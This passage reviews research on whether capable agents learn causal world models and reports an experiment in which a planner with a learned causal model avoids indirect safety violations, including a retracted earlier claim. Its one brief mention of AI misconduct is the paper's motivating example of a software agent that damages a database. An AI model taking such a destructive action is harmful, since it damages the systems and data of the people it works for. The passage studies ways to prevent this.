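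Richens and Everitt argue that sufficiently capable agents must have learned causal models good enough to support formal definitions of harm and intent. Their argument does not establish this for harm to people whose losses do not affect the agent's utility. Their theorem also recovers only probabilities under interventions, which may not determine how much harm an action does, as in the example of the two medical treatments.

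Richens and Everitt's result also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the utility through the environment. This holds for an image classifier but not for the farmer, whose pump waters the crop. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment. Even with such an extension, an observer cannot learn about the fish from the farmer's decisions alone if those decisions would be the same whatever happened to the fish.

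Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy then determines the probability P of moving from one state to another under a given action, with an error of at most

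√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The goals can involve any state, so this result covers the fish if they are part of the state and the agent is competent at goals that concern them. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For a perfect agent with n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent might treat a side effect that happens one time in a hundred as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to avoid damage. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned these probabilities.

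### A planner that rejects unsafe actions

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested whether a learned causal model helps an agent avoid indirect consequences. The experiment used seven randomly generated causal models, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable depends on the values of a few others one step earlier, so the graph is acyclic once unrolled over time.

The agent learns a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It trains on 10,000 steps, and in about half of them a randomly chosen variable is set to a random value. A planner then simulates six possible actions for three steps each. It rejects any action that it predicts will push a safety variable past a threshold, and chooses the most promising of the rest. If it rejects all six, it does nothing. The safety variable is the one with the most upstream causes, so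 that most of the danger is indirect.

Madapathi compared the planner's rate of safety violations, v, with that of an oracle, which simulates the true functions, and that of a planner that assumes actions have no effect:

excess violations = (v − v_oracle) / (v_no effect − v_oracle).

On one of the smaller graphs, the oracle violated the safety condition in 3.7% of cases, the planner that predicted no effect in 37.7%, and the planner with the causal model in 7.6%. The causal-model planner's score was therefore (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11.

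The causal model has a separate small neural network for each variable, learns which other variables feed into each one, and treats an action as an intervention. The three baselines are neural networks without this structure, which receive the action as another input. Madapathi also tested the baselines with a corrected planner, which replaces the predicted value of any variable the action sets with the value the action gave it, then continues the simulation.

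| Excess violations | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best baseline, corrected | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Best baseline, uncorrected | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Causal model, learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Causal model given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

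For single-variable actions on the small graphs, the causal model was safer than the best baseline in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons, which is within the noise. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, where the causal model was safer than each baseline in at least 13 of 15 comparisons. Such actions never occurred in training, and one would expect separate mechanisms to help with them because the model can combine two interventions that it was trained on only one at a time. The results for 20 variables are similar but come from only two graphs. The planner reached its goal about as often as the best of the others or more often, so it did not achieve its scores by refusing to act.

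The correction accounts for much of the difference between the causal model and the baselines. On the small graphs, it reduced excess violations from 0.49 to 0.38 for one baseline and from 0.45 to 0.36 for another. Any designer who knows which variables an action sets can apply it without learning a graph.

The choice of variables mattered more than the causal structure. The version with latent variables first translates what it observes into variables of its own, then applies the causal structure to those. An action on the third observed variable becomes an intervention on the third latent variable, but nothing in the training ensures that the two correspond. This version did worse than every baseline on the small graphs. Correcting its handling of actions lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.34.

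On the 10-variable graphs, the causal model over observed variables found every arrow and added no false ones. On the larger graphs, it missed two to four of about 60 arrows. Madapathi attributes the gap between 0.41 and 0.34 to these missing arrows, but it could have another cause, because a version trained with additional counterfactual data missed just as many on average and scored 0.33. Even with the true graph, the planner did much worse than the oracle, because it still had to estimate the functions from noisy data.

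In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a transformer, a common type of neural network, but withdrew the claim after rerunning the experiments. In every run, the original causal model had learned a graph with no arrows, so it could not predict any indirect effect. It still did well because the test contained no indirect effects that mattered. Each action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the training data. When Madapathi moved them into the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

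The new experiment is better designed, but it has a single author, Madapathi, who works at the company ThinkingDBx. It did not test language models, although the paper's motivating example is a software agent that damages a database. Its conditions also favour the causal model. The environments are synthetic, their functions have the same general form as the model's, and the agent knows which variable each action sets. The planner knows in advance which variable is the safety variable and observes it at every step. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent can predict a side effect that someone has already identified. The governor could not have identified the snake breeding in advance.
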